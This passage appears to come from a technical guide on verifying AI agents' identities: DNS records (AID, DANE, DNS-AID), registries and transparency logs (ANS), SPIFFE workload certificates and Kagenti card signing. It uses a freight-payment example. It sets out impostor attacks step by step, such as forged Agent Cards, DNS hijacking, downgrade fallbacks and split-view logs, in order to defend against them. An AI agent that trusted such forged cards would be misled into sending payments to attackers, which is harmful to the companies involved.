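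The copied record therefore still works against a default client if Norden Freight's server runs older software. Agent Community acknowledge that only the "require" setting prevents this, reasoning that an attacker's endpoint could ignore the header. That reason is weak, because an attacker who runs an endpoint and holds its key could just as easily sign any domain. The setting matters more for honest servers that don't support binding yet, since those are the ones a stranger can falsely claim, but it also makes agents on those servers unreachable. The next major version, aid3, should reject unbound proofs by default.

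Domain binding does nothing against the lookalike norden-freight.example, because the attacker's server does serve the hyphenated domain and can truthfully sign its name.

### How separate DNS is from the web host

AID is most useful against an intruder on Norden Freight's web host, who can rewrite the Agent Card but not the TXT record. A client that takes the endpoint and key from DNS still reaches the real payment server. The intruder would need access to that server or its private key to pass the challenge.

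An A2A client loses this protection if it completes the proof at u and then sends the task to a different address listed in an Agent Card, because the proof does not cover the server at that address. The client should send tasks only to u, or treat a different address in the card as a failure.

AID's fallback has a similar weakness. When a client finds no AID record in DNS, or the lookup fails, it may fetch a file at /.well-known/agent on the same host. The intruder on the web host can put their own endpoint and key in that file, and their server will pass the challenge. Companies that have never published an AID record in DNS are the most exposed. AID clients label such a result "well-known-tls" to distinguish it from one found in DNS, and an administrator can turn the fallback off.

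The record gives a new client almost no protection against an intruder who can change the company's DNS. The intruder can replace both u and k and answer the challenge with the new private key. If the intruder also gets a new certificate, the endpoint, key and certificate will all agree, even though a single stolen DNS password was enough to set up all three. A company that buys DNS and web hosting through one account has even less separation, since the same password may open both.

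### What DNSSEC adds

Ordinary DNS replies are unsigned, so an attacker who can tamper with a client's network traffic, or plant a false reply in a DNS cache, could give the client a record with the attacker's own endpoint and key. The HTTPS check would pass, as it does for a lookalike domain.

With DNSSEC, the owner of nordenfreight.example signs the domain's DNS records with a key, and the operator of .example publishes a signed hash of that key. The chain continues up to the DNS root, whose key the checking software holds as a trust anchor. A reply altered in transit fails the check. DNSSEC can also prove that a record doesn't exist, so an attacker on the network can't push the client to the web fallback by secretly removing the AID record.

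DNSSEC doesn't stop an intruder who has the password to the DNS account, because many DNS providers sign customers' records automatically and will sign the intruder's changes too. The owner of the lookalike domain can also turn on DNSSEC and have valid signatures. *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) similarly states that validated records show that someone in control of the domain's DNS placed them there, but that the agent they lead to may still be malicious.

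AID only recommends DNSSEC. By default it trusts the DNS resolver, the server that looks up names for the client, to deliver records unchanged.

### When the key disappears from the record

Since k is optional, an intruder who can edit the domain's DNS records can avoid the challenge by deleting k and changing u. The record is still valid, and a client seeing the domain for the first time has no reason to expect a key, so it skips the proof.

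Nemethi (2026), in *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)*, the version of the specification submitted to the IETF, defines two sets of client rules:

| Situation | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| The record has no key | Accept | Reject |
| The client cannot validate DNSSEC | Warn and continue | Reject |
| Only the web fallback gives a result | Accept | Reject |
| A key seen earlier has disappeared or changed | Warn | Reject |
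| The proof does not cover the domain | Accept | Reject |

A client can notice that a key has disappeared only if it remembers the key. This is trust on first use, with DNS as the source of the first key. The client has to store the key's fingerprint outside its ordinary DNS cache, because it must discard cached records when their lifetime ends, and AID recommends a lifetime of 5 to 15 minutes. It should also store the AID version, since an intruder might remove the aid2 record and leave only one in the older aid1 format.

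An unattended orchestrator should treat a missing key like a changed SSH key, and stop until someone has asked Norden Freight about it.

Rejecting every record without a key would stop the deletion trick even at first contact. It would not stop an intruder who replaced the key instead of deleting it, and it would also cut off honest agents that have never published one, including the project's own MCP server. Agent Community's *AID*, an overview of the specification, prints that server's live record, which has no k.

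Once the key k is in the DNS record, clients must verify the proof, so a fault in the server's signing code makes the agent unreachable. One likely fault is signing the wrong host name. If a machine in front of the agent decrypts traffic and forwards it, the agent's program may see an internal host name and sign that instead of the public one the client expects.

### DANE and the DNS-AID draft

Publishing keys in DNS is an older idea than AI agents. In 2012 the IETF published RFC 6698, which defines DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities (DANE). Under DANE, a domain owner uses a TLSA record to state which certificate or public key a server should present. Norden Freight could publish this one:

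```
_443._tcp.pay.nordenfreight.example. IN TLSA 3 1 1 5d41c0...e97b
```

The 3 means the record identifies the server's own key or certificate, without relying on a certificate authority. The second number means the value comes from the public key alone, and the third means the hash function is SHA-256. The final value is the fingerprint that the shop's administrator stored as a pin in the previous section, so a TLSA record is in effect a pin that the domain owner publishes for everyone.

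DANE checks the key that protects the connection, so an intruder who diverts traffic and relays messages to the real server fails unless they can also change the TLSA record. AID's separate key, by contrast, stays the same when the certificate changes, and it can identify one agent on a hosting platform that uses a single certificate for many customers.

DANE depends on DNSSEC, and few servers on the public internet have TLSA records. Mozley and colleagues therefore advise against requiring TLSA records by default. Their usual client compares the server's certificate with a TLSA record if one exists and otherwise falls back to the ordinary certificate check. Someone who controls the DNS account can exploit this fallback by deleting the TLSA record, much as with AID's k.

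Their own proposal, DNS-AID, is separate from AID despite the name. It publishes an agent's address, port and protocol in SVCB records, which are DNS records designed for locating services. It relies on the certificate check for the server's identity, with a TLSA record as an option, and has no signed challenge like AID's.

With DNS-AID, the supplier can also publish a hash of the agent's capability description in DNS. If an intruder on the web host edits the description, it no longer matches the hash and the client must refuse to use the description. This works like pinning the whole card, except that the supplier updates the hash for everyone, and must do so after every edit. Clients that have cached the old DNS record will reject the new description until that record expires.

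The record type affects who can take part. TXT records work almost everywhere. A third of DNS providers can't publish SVCB records yet, according to a summary of one post in Agent Community's *Catch up on ICANN87*, although the project plans to use them eventually.

Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues at Verisign, which runs the .com registry, instead propose a new record type in *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (2026). The record combines the endpoint, protocol and capabilities with a DANE-style fingerprint, and a client must discard any record that fails DNSSEC validation. Because everything is in one record, a client never has to act on partial information when one of several lookups fails. But DNS software and providers must support the new type before companies can publish it.

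### Standards and use

DANE is the only established standard among these designs. The IETF version of AID and Verisign's proposal are individual drafts, which anyone may submit. Unless renewed, the AID draft expires in March 2027 and Verisign's in May 2027. The May 2026 version of DNS-AID expired on November 28.

On October 22, 2026, the IETF approved a working group on agent discovery. Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), commits the group to considering DNS as a basis for its protocol and to protecting the integrity of discovery information. It leaves managing agents' identities and evaluating their trustworthiness out of scope for now. The group could therefore standardise how a client finds an endpoint from a domain without specifying how the client checks that the domain belongs to the right company.

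There is little evidence of use. Nemethi writes that AID has been in deployment since mid-2025, with software libraries in six languages, but doesn't say how many domains use it. For DNS-AID, Socket's *dns-aid*, a package-tracking page, showed 106 weekly downloads of the reference software around August 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *DNS-AID* recorded four stars on the project's code repository in March, less than two months after its creation. These figures don't suggest wide use, but they are poor measures of deployment because a company can publish DNS records without downloading the software or starring the repository.

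## Registries and transparency logs

A client that reads a key from DNS gets it from whoever controls the domain. A registry adds another party: a service, run by someone other than the agent, that records which names, keys and endpoints belong together. It counts as an independent source only if its operator does the following:

| Duty | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Check that the applicant controls the name | Anyone could register a key for nordenfreight.example |
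| Record the name, key and endpoint together | An attacker could combine the genuine name with another server |
| Sign the record | Someone who passes the record on could change it |
| Let others verify the record and its history | The operator could give one client a false answer unnoticed |

The client also needs the registry's public key in advance, for example bundled with its software. Taking that key from the registry's reply would be the same mistake as following a card's jku.

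A directory that only stores submitted cards performs none of these duties. The owner of norden-freight.example can submit the forged payment card, and the directory will offer it to every orchestrator that searches for freight payments. The listing gives orchestrators no more reason to believe the card, and even a signature from the directory would show only that the directory had stored it. If the directory lists forgeries next to the original, orchestrators also face the choice that models usually got wrong in Li and colleagues' tests.

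A directory operator can fix this by checking names, for instance with AID's signed challenge, or by relying on a registry that checks them.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open specification for a registry based on domain names. It began with a 2025 paper, *Agent Name Service (ANS)*. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an April draft that expired in October, simplified the design. The Linux Foundation made ANS one of its projects on November 10, 2026. The specification has seven documents, which are still drafts according to the project's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*.

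Under the April draft, Norden Freight would register its payment agent as follows:

1. The company sends a registration authority the host name pay.nordenfreight.example, a version number, a display name, at least one endpoint and a public key. It keeps the private key.
2. The authority asks the company to place a random value in its DNS or on its web server, as a certificate authority does.
3. The authority obtains two certificates. The Server Certificate comes from a public certificate authority and covers the host name. The Identity Certificate comes from a private one and contains the agent's full name, ans://v1.0.0.pay.nordenfreight.example. Public authorities may not put a name of this kind in a web server's certificate.
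4. The authority signs a record with the host name, the version and the fingerprints of both certificates, and submits it to a transparency log. Nobody can withdraw the entry after this.
5. The company publishes DNS records that the authority has drafted. One of them, _ans-badge, gives the address of the log entry.

The November documents keep the domain check as the only required proof of identity, according to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written news summary. They make the Identity Certificate optional and don't require DNSSEC. A client checks a single certificate, confirming that the log holds it for this agent, the registration is still valid, and the other side has the matching private key.

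*ans-verify*, a software library for ANS clients, shows what this involves in practice. Once the shop's orchestrator has connected to pay.nordenfreight.example and received the server's certificate, the library does the following:

1. It looks up the _ans-badge record for that host and reads the address of the log entry.
2. It downloads the entry and checks the status of the registration.
3. It compares the certificate's fingerprint with the one in the entry.
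4. It compares the host name in the certificate with the one in the entry.
5. If the developer has asked for it, it also checks the TLSA record.

By default, the library downloads the entry from any address that the DNS record gives. An intruder in Norden Freight's DNS can point the record to their own server and return an entry containing the fingerprint of their own certificate, so every comparison succeeds. To prevent this, the developer has to list the logs that the client trusts. The library then rejects any other address before contacting it.

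The library can also check signed receipts from the log, using log keys the client stored beforehand. If the server sends no receipt, the library goes back to the steps above unless the developer has chosen a stricter policy.

The April draft allows a similar fallback. A client that can't reach the log may rely on the server's certificate and the TLSA record, as long as it records the downgrade. An attacker who controls the domain's DNS can replace both, so a client that sends payments should stop instead, as *ans-verify* does by default.

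The operator declares the version number in an ANS name. Courtney and colleagues require a new registration after every change to the agent's software, but the log can't show which code is running on the server. They list that problem as future work.

### A log with four entries

A transparency log is a public append-only record in which others can detect wrong or conflicting entries. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. The resulting structure is called a hash tree or Merkle tree.

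Real logs use a function such as SHA-256. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that every hash is a number from 0 to 99, and that the log combines a left hash *x* and a right hash *y* by keeping the last two digits of 3*x* + 5*y*:

*C*(*x*, *y*) = (3*x* + 5*y*) mod 100.

This function would be useless for security, because anyone could find other inputs with the same result. The log has four entries:

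| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay.nordenfreight.example with Norden Freight's certificate | 12 |
| 2 | A train company's ticket agent | 45 |
| 3 | A hotel's booking agent | 71 |
| 4 | pay.nordenfreight.example with an intruder's certificate | 30 |

The operator computes *C*(12, 45) = 61 for the left half and *C*(71, 30) = 63 for the right half. The root is *C*(61, 63) = 98:

```
            98
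          /    \
        61      63
       /  \    /  \
     12   45  71   30
```

The operator then signs the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. The proof for entry 1 contains the entry's position, the size of the tree, the hashes 45 and 63, and the signed root. The client hashes the entry it received and gets 12. It computes *C*(12, 45) = 61 and *C*(61, 63) = 98, compares 98 with the root, and verifies the signature with the log's public key. If somebody had altered the entry so that its hash was 13, the client would get 64 and then 7, and the proof would fail.

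The proof stays small because each extra hash doubles the number of entries it can cover. For a log with a billion entries, the proof contains about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

The operator can also prove that the log has only grown, using a consistency proof. Suppose a client saved the root, 61, when the log had two entries. The operator sends the client 63, and the client computes *C*(61, 63) = 98, which is the current root. If the hash function is secure, the operator could not have changed or removed entry 1 or 2 since then, because the left half would no longer be 61.

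### Who would notice the false entry

Entry 4 is false, but its inclusion proof is as valid as the one for entry 1, because an inclusion proof shows only that an entry is public. The proof for entry 4 contains 71 and 61 and leads to the same root, 98. The intruder passed the domain check by taking over Norden Freight's DNS, and the registration authority signed the record in good faith.

One of the April draft's rules would even help the intruder. If a new operator registers a host that already has an active registration under another provider, the authority must revoke the earlier registration. This makes sense when a domain has been sold, but the authority can't tell a sale from a break-in by looking at DNS.

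The draft also provides for monitoring services, which compare each agent's live DNS records and published metadata with the log and are supposed to detect a DNS change within 24 hours. They would probably miss this attack, because the intruder controls the DNS records and can make them match entry 4.

Norden Freight would recognise the entry as one it never requested, but someone at the company has to be watching the log, or the company has to give a monitoring service a list of its real keys. Until someone reacts, orchestrators that check the log will accept the intruder's server. A payment takes seconds, so the log is more likely to shorten the attack than to prevent the first losses. The log also preserves evidence of the attack. If the key were published only in DNS, the intruder could restore the old record afterwards and leave much less of a public trace.

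### Two versions of one log

A dishonest operator can hide a false entry from the people who would recognise it. Suppose one company runs both the registration authority and the log. It shows the shop the tree above, and shows everyone else a tree in which entry 4 is a harmless weather agent with the hash 88. The right half of the second tree hashes to *C*(71, 88) = 53, and the tree's root is *C*(61, 53) = 48.

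Both roots carry the operator's valid signature. The shop's proof for the intruder's certificate correctly leads to root 98. Norden Freight checks the log every day, sees the tree with root 48, and finds nothing wrong.

The shop and Norden Freight can detect the fraud by comparing roots. They would find two different signed roots for the same four-entry log, which an honest operator would never produce, and could show the pair to anyone as evidence. If the two trees had different sizes, they could ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it would be unable to provide.

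Customers and suppliers are unlikely to compare roots on their own initiative. Courtney and colleagues therefore propose that the operator publish each root, with an independent timestamp, on a shared ledger that it doesn't control. This helps only if the client checks that the root in its proof is on the ledger. The draft's five-step procedure for careful verification and the *ans-verify* documentation both omit this check. A client that followed either would accept 98 without learning that everyone else had 48.

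### NANDA and AGNTCY

In ANS, the registration authority vouches for the link between a domain and a key. Other designs leave more of this to outside issuers.

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argues that DNS is too slow for agents that may move every few seconds. It proposes the NANDA index, which holds a signed record of at most 120 bytes for each agent. The record gives addresses for the agent's AgentFacts, a longer signed document that lists its endpoints and abilities. The operator can host this document anywhere and update it without changing the index. The document's signature covers the endpoints, so the host can't redirect clients to another server.

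The value of that signature depends on who made it. In one part of the design, agents sign their own AgentFacts, which gives a new client no more assurance than a self-signed Agent Card. In another, companies, consortiums or certification authorities sign them, and clients accept only issuers on an approved list. The index doesn't resolve this question, since NANDA, according to Raskar and colleagues, "need not authenticate, authorize and govern all agents". An entry such as @company:shop leads to an address that the company itself administers.

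AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can use the login system a company already has for its staff, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* explains that the company registers its agent there, and AGNTCY derives the agent's identifier from that registration. An issuer then signs an Agent Badge, a credential that can contain the whole Agent Card, and publishes it on a server called an identity node. Companies can also issue identities themselves, without a login provider.

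The identifier in AGNTCY's sample badge is OKTA-0oa9z8y7x6w5V4u3t2s1, and the shop could learn nothing about Norden Freight from it. The badge also names its issuer, but an attacker can become an issuer too, so AGNTCY treats verifying a badge and trusting its issuer as separate decisions.

| Statement | Who vouches for it | What the client must already have |
|---|---|---|
| This key belongs to this domain (ANS) | The registration authority, after a domain check | The keys of authorities and logs it trusts |
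| This agent's AgentFacts are at this address (NANDA index) | The operator of the index | The index's key |
| This agent has these endpoints and abilities (AgentFacts) | The agent itself or an outside issuer | A list of accepted issuers |
| This card belongs to this agent identifier (AGNTCY) | The badge's issuer, often the agent's own company | A reason to trust that issuer |

These systems can also be combined. The Linux Foundation reports that AGNTCY's directory of agents now supports checking ANS identities.

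### Concentrated trust

A registry that many clients rely on is an attractive target, and its own operator could abuse it. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that one company may run both the authority and the log for a registration, and could then forge entries with no independent check. They also warn that if someone steals the log's signing key, every entry in the log becomes untrustworthy.

In June the Linux Foundation (2026) promised that ANS would work without "proprietary registries or centralized control". So far much of it depends on the domain seller GoDaddy. GoDaddy runs an ANS registry, described in its *Discover Verified*, and Le Fil IA reports that the reference code first appeared under GoDaddy's account. Under the April draft, ANS would also start with a single registration authority, whose root certificate comes with the client software.

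In the long term, the draft proposes many authorities, with one company registering the agent and another running the log, so that no single company could forge an entry and hide it. But if a client accepts ten authorities, an attacker has to deceive only the most careless of them, and Norden Freight has ten logs to watch. A client can avoid this by recording which authority each supplier uses. For its most important suppliers, it can also pin a key from a contract, which exposes a forged registry entry even if every signature in the registry is valid.

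The Groundmark project uses no central registry, according to *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* in Domain Brief, a German newsletter on domain names. The agent signs its requests and publishes the matching public key in a DNS TXT record, which DNSSEC protects. An identity service confirms the operator's details. Clients still have to trust an identity service, but each service must disclose how it checks operators, so clients have some basis for choosing one.

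### The right key for the wrong name

An honest registry will also certify norden-freight.example, because the attacker owns that domain and can pass the domain check. The attacker then receives genuine certificates and a log entry, and can choose "Norden Freight Payments" as the display name. ANS requires a display name of up to 64 characters, but none of the checks in the April draft covers it. If an orchestrator picks this agent, every signature and fingerprint check will pass.

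Courtney and colleagues begin their draft with an example in which a payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier and a lookalike domain presents a valid certificate. They point out that the certificate proves only control of the domain. The minimum ANS registration proves nothing more about who owns the agent, so it doesn't solve this problem.

Let *q* be the probability that the orchestrator picks the right name, and *r* the probability that the registry then supplies the right key. The task reaches the right company with probability *qr*, which equals *q* if the registry is perfect (*r* = 1). If the orchestrator picks a lookalike for 3 payments in 100, those 3 still go to the attacker. Reducing that number requires changing how the orchestrator gets the name.

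One remedy is for the registry to verify organisations as well as domains. An authority can look up Norden Freight in an official company register and confirm that the applicant acts for it. The original ANS paper gave this task to the registration authority. The April draft made it optional and let a company add its Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for organisations. The Linux Foundation's June announcement also mentioned these identifiers. They are the part of ANS that would help most against a lookalike, but the November documents list them as postponed, according to Le Fil IA.

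The authority should check that an applicant has the right to use the Legal Entity Identifier it submits. These codes are public, so an attacker could otherwise submit Norden Freight's. The client should then compare the verified code with the one in the shop's supplier records. If it compares only names, it may accept an unrelated company that has registered as "Norden Freight" in another country.

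A curated list is simpler and works today. The shop's administrator enters nordenfreight.example as the only domain for freight payments, and the orchestrator's software blocks payments to any other. The registry can then supply the domain's current key, so the administrator has to update the list for every new supplier but not when a key changes. As with a pin, each entry is only as reliable as the source the administrator got it from.

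Suppliers that aren't on the list can be referred to a person for approval. AGNTCY's access rules have a "Needs Approval" setting that holds the call, sends a notification to a registered device showing the caller, the requested agent or tool and the operation, and waits for an answer. A2A also lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation, but the remote agent decides when to ask. An impostor that has already received the bank card details has no reason to ask, so the approval has to come before the orchestrator sends the task.

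The person also needs information that could reveal the mistake. Someone who sees only the name "Norden Freight Payments" is likely to approve the lookalike as readily as the genuine agent. A notification would be more useful if it showed the full domain, any verified organisation name, and whether the company has paid this supplier before. Asking only about the first payment to a new supplier would keep requests few enough for people to read.

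## Identities issued by the platform that runs the agent

A registry depends on what applicants can prove about themselves. The platform that runs an agent has more direct evidence, because it started the program and can see which account the program runs under. It can issue the program a workload identity, a short-lived credential that names the program. The deployment system is the out-of-band channel here, and an attacker can't change it by publishing an Agent Card.

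Suppose Norden Freight runs its agents on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. A booking agent takes orders and passes the charges to the payment agent. Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, often one per team, and runs each program under a service account. The payment agent runs in the namespace "payments" under the account "payment-processor". An attacker has taken over a customer chatbot that runs in the namespace "marketing".

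### How a program gets its certificate

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards for workload identity. Under SPIFFE, the payment agent's name could be:

```
spiffe://nordenfreight.example/ns/payments/sa/payment-processor
```

The part before the path, nordenfreight.example, is the trust domain, which is a group of identities that share one issuing authority. The administrator decides what the path means.

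SPIRE is software that issues these identities. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process, which for the payment agent would go as follows:

1. An administrator registers the name with the SPIRE server, along with the properties a program needs to receive it. Here these are the namespace and the service account.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, it sends an identity document from Amazon, which the server checks with Amazon.
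3. The server sends the helper the entries for that machine and signs certificates for them.
4. The payment agent asks the helper for its identity over a local connection.
5. The helper gets the caller's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up the namespace and service account.
6. The helper finds the matching entry and returns the certificate, its private key and the root certificates for checking other programs.

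The payment agent never states its own name in this exchange. If the chatbot asks for an identity, it gets the marketing identity, regardless of what its Agent Card contains.

The certificates in Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) last one hour and renew automatically. Pinning an individual certificate would be impractical, so other programs store the root key and the name they expect.

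The name distinguishes agents only by the properties it is based on. Alauda's *Security Architecture*, a vendor's guide to running agents on Kubernetes, advises giving each agent its own service account, because agents that share an account get the same identity. An intruder who can start programs under the "payment-processor" account gets a genuine payment certificate. Norden Freight therefore has to control who can deploy to that namespace as carefully as it protects the root key.

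### Mutual TLS and the expected name

In ordinary HTTPS, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too, and each side proves that it holds the matching private key. When the booking agent calls the payment agent, each can learn the other's SPIFFE name before either sends any data.

The verifier still has to compare the SPIFFE name in the certificate with the expected one. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID*, the standard for these certificates, requires the verifier to check the chain of signatures up to the root. The certificate must contain exactly one SPIFFE name, with a path, and must not be usable for signing other certificates. The chatbot's certificate passes all of these checks because it is a genuine certificate for a chatbot.

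IETF's *RFC 9525*, the standard for checking a server's identity in TLS, requires the client to compare the name the server presents with a name the client already has. SPIFFE's library for the Go programming language makes developers choose how strict this comparison is. Debian's *authorizer.go*, a copy of the relevant file, includes these options:

| Option chosen by the booking agent's developer | Payment agent answers | Chatbot answers | Partner company's agent answers |
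|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorizeAny | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| AuthorizeMemberOf, with Norden Freight's trust domain | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| AuthorizeID, with the payment agent's name | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The last column assumes that the booking agent has the partner's root key. Only AuthorizeID keeps the bank card details away from the chatbot. The sample code in SPIFFE's *Mutually Authenticated TLS (mTLS)* uses AuthorizeID on both sides of the connection.

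The expected name has to come from the booking agent's configuration, not from the Agent Card, where the attacker could write the chatbot's name.

The certificate may also identify something broader than one AI agent. In Red Hat's demonstration, a single service called agent-service makes the calls, and its certificate contains that name. A separate signed token identifies the agent, such as summarizer-tech, and the user who delegated the work to it. A client that checks only the certificate can't distinguish between the agents behind that service.

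### A false "Payment Processor" card

In May 2026 Red Hat described a way to connect Agent Cards to these identities using Kagenti, a program that manages agents on Kubernetes. The design binds the card to a workload, signs the card, and controls traffic while the agents run.

Suppose the attacker makes the chatbot publish a copy of the payment agent's card, with the name "Payment Processor" and the chatbot's own address as the endpoint.

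**Binding.** Kagenti allows only a program with the approved namespace and service account to serve a given card. When an agent starts, a setup program gets the agent's SPIFFE certificate and signs the card with the matching private key. Kagenti checks the certificate against SPIRE's root certificates and reads the name in it. The false card fails this check because its certificate names the marketing chatbot instead of the approved program.

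In strict mode, Kagenti then marks the card as untrusted. In audit mode, which Red Hat provides for gradual adoption, it logs a warning but still trusts the card for discovery, so the booking agent could find and choose the false card.

The binding also has to be specific to the payment role. If an administrator approved the chatbot to serve any card it published, a card called "Payment Processor" would pass because the service account would match.

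The attacker can't reuse the genuine card's signature on the false card, because the signature covers the card's canonical form, including the endpoint. But the attacker could sign the false card with the chatbot's key. That signature would be valid, and a client that checks only the signature and the root would accept it. The client also has to check that the SPIFFE name in the certificate is the payment agent's.

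An optional component of Kagenti lets agents without a verified signature communicate only with the cluster's management software. In strict mode with this component enabled, the booking agent can't send a payment task to the chatbot, even if its language model has chosen the false card.

Red Hat planned finer rules based on callers' identities, such as allowing only approved finance programs to call the payment agent. Such a rule protects the payment agent from unwanted callers, but stopping the booking agent from calling an impostor requires a rule on the booking agent's outgoing calls or a check of the server's name. Alauda's version can apply rules to both incoming and outgoing requests and refuses a request unless a rule allows it.

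Rules for whole namespaces are simpler but less precise. The sample configuration in Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) requires mutual TLS and lets all agents in one namespace call each other. Such a rule would be too broad if the attacker had taken over another program in "payments".

These protections also have to be turned on, and in Alauda's version the whole security profile is off by default. Its "permissive" setting for mutual TLS also accepts unencrypted connections, which is useful during a migration but lets a program without a certificate connect.

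### Cards altered before deployment

An attacker may be able to change the genuine card before the payment agent starts, for instance in the storage where the company keeps its finished software. The real payment agent then signs a card that contains the attacker's endpoint. The binding is correct and the signature is valid, so Kagenti accepts the card.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (August 2026) adds a second signature to deal with this. The automated system that builds the software signs the card with a certificate valid for a few minutes, and a public transparency log records the signature. Before accepting the card, the management program, by then called Rossoctl, checks that the signature came from the expected code repository and build process.

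Rossoctl accepts cards that have no build signature, even in enforcement mode. Red Hat chose this so that companies could add signatures gradually. An attacker who can replace the stored card can therefore remove its build signature, and the payment agent will sign the card without it. To prevent this, an administrator has to require a build signature on every payment card.

### At the edge of the organisation

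The shop's orchestrator runs on another company's platform and has no reason to accept Norden Freight's root key. It can't rely on the name in the certificate either, because SPIFFE lets anyone choose any trust domain name, with no central registry and no check of who owns the matching web domain. An attacker can set up a SPIRE server, call its trust domain nordenfreight.example, and issue a certificate with the payment agent's exact name that differs from the real one only in the root key behind it.

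The shop must therefore get Norden Freight's root key by another route, such as the supply contract. It then pins that one key instead of a key for each agent, so individual certificates can change every hour without affecting the pin. If 10 companies each run 50 agents, and each company pins every outside agent, they store 10 × 9 × 50 = 4,500 records in total. Pinning root keys instead takes 10 × 9 = 90 records.

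A root key also gives the other company more power than an agent's key does. Norden Freight's SPIRE server can issue any identity in its trust domain, so an intruder who controls that server can impersonate every agent the company runs. The shop still needs the payment agent's exact name, because Norden Freight's chatbot has a valid certificate under the same root.

### SPIFFE federation

Companies replace their root keys from time to time, so copying them once from a contract isn't enough. SPIFFE federation lets one company publish its current keys in a file, called a bundle, which the other downloads regularly. According to SPIFFE, the shop must first have three settings:

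```
Bundle Endpoint URL:     https://nordenfreight.example/bundle.json
Bundle Endpoint Profile: https_web
Trust Domain:            nordenfreight.example
```

These settings let the shop verify Norden Freight's agents, but Norden Freight needs its own settings to verify the shop before the two can use mutual TLS.

The profile determines how the shop checks the server that provides the bundle. With https_web, the shop uses the ordinary web certificate check. An intruder in Norden Freight's DNS could obtain a web certificate, serve a bundle containing the intruder's own root key, and impersonate any of the company's agents. With https_spiffe, the server has to present a SPIFFE certificate with a particular name. If Norden Freight serves its own bundle this way, the shop must first get a copy of the root keys from elsewhere. The DNS intruder can't produce a certificate that matches those keys.

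The shop's software must not infer a bundle's trust domain from the URL where it downloads the bundle. SPIFFE gives the example of a hosting company, MyPage, whose customer Alice can publish files under mypage.example.com/alice. If another customer's software downloaded Alice's bundle from there and assumed it belonged to the trust domain mypage.example.com, Alice could impersonate MyPage.

The software also has to keep each company's root keys separate. Otherwise, one carrier could issue a certificate in Norden Freight's name, the same problem that arises when card-signing keys are kept in a single store.

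All of this depends on how the shop got the settings. SPIFFE warns that email is generally a poor way to send them, because an attacker can alter or forge it. The login server in Janssen Project's *spiffe client auth* uses only the bundle addresses its administrator has entered and ignores any supplied by the party it is checking.

### Agents that create other agents

SPIRE needs an entry for a program before it can issue an identity, but an agent may start helpers while it works. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that participants at a recent IETF meeting discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. Flanagan asks what a service needs to know about a subagent that another agent has created.

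One answer is to record the parent agent in the child's certificate, along with limits on what the child may do. Trujillo (2026) proposes this in *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*, an individual IETF draft (draft-tonyai-a2a-trust). Each agent has a template that lists its permissions (scopes), the children it may create, and its maximum lifetime. The template's owner and a separate policy authority both sign the template, and a registry then copies it into the agent's certificate.

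To create a child, the parent sends the registry a request, and the registry checks that:

1. the parent's certificate allows it to create this child
2. the child's template is registered and still valid, and the parent's organisation owns it or has permission to use it
3. the parent's current policy, which its owner can change without a new certificate, also allows this child
4. the parent has every scope requested for the child
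5. the parent has not reached its limit on children, and this child doesn't already have a valid certificate.

If any check fails, the registry refuses to issue the child's certificate. Otherwise it issues one that includes the parent's identifier. Agents can't issue certificates themselves, because that would let a parent skip these checks.

Suppose the payment agent has the scopes read:invoices and charge:card, and creates a helper with only read:invoices. An attacker who hijacks the helper can't use it to create another agent with charge:card. If *Sᵢ* is the set of scopes of the *i*-th agent in a chain, the fourth check ensures that

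*Sₙ* ⊆ … ⊆ *S₁* ⊆ *S₀*.

Trujillo warns that ordinary certificate validation does not check whether a child has more permissions than its parent. A service that receives a request has to compare the scopes itself, or it may accept a correctly signed certificate for a child with too many permissions.

The draft contradicts itself when a parent requests fewer scopes than the child's template contains. One rule requires the registry to copy the template into the certificate unchanged, and another requires it to issue only the requested scopes.

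The design suits helpers that a company has planned in advance. A template defines exactly one agent, so a company that wants 20 identical helpers at once needs 20 templates, each with two signatures. An agent also can't create a kind of helper that nobody has registered. With Prakash's key-based names, by contrast, an orchestrator can generate a helper's identity on the spot, without a registry.

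There is little practical experience with the proposal. Trujillo wrote all three known implementations, and only one follows the September version of the draft.

Companies can also let each other's agents create child agents. Norden Freight could sign a grant that lets the shop's orchestrator start an agent from one of Norden Freight's templates, with limits on the agent's scopes, the number of copies running at once and how long the grant lasts. Norden Freight's registry would issue the new agent's certificate. To verify it, the shop needs a root key it already trusts. That key can belong to Norden Freight's registry, an authority the two companies share or a public authority. The draft lets the companies choose.

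## Changing, revoking and losing keys

Every key in this scheme, from the payment agent's signing key to a company's root key, will eventually need replacing because it is old, stolen or lost. A client that pinned the old key will then receive a different one from the server, as it would if an impostor answered. The client can't distinguish the two cases unless it can verify the new key through a source it already trusts.

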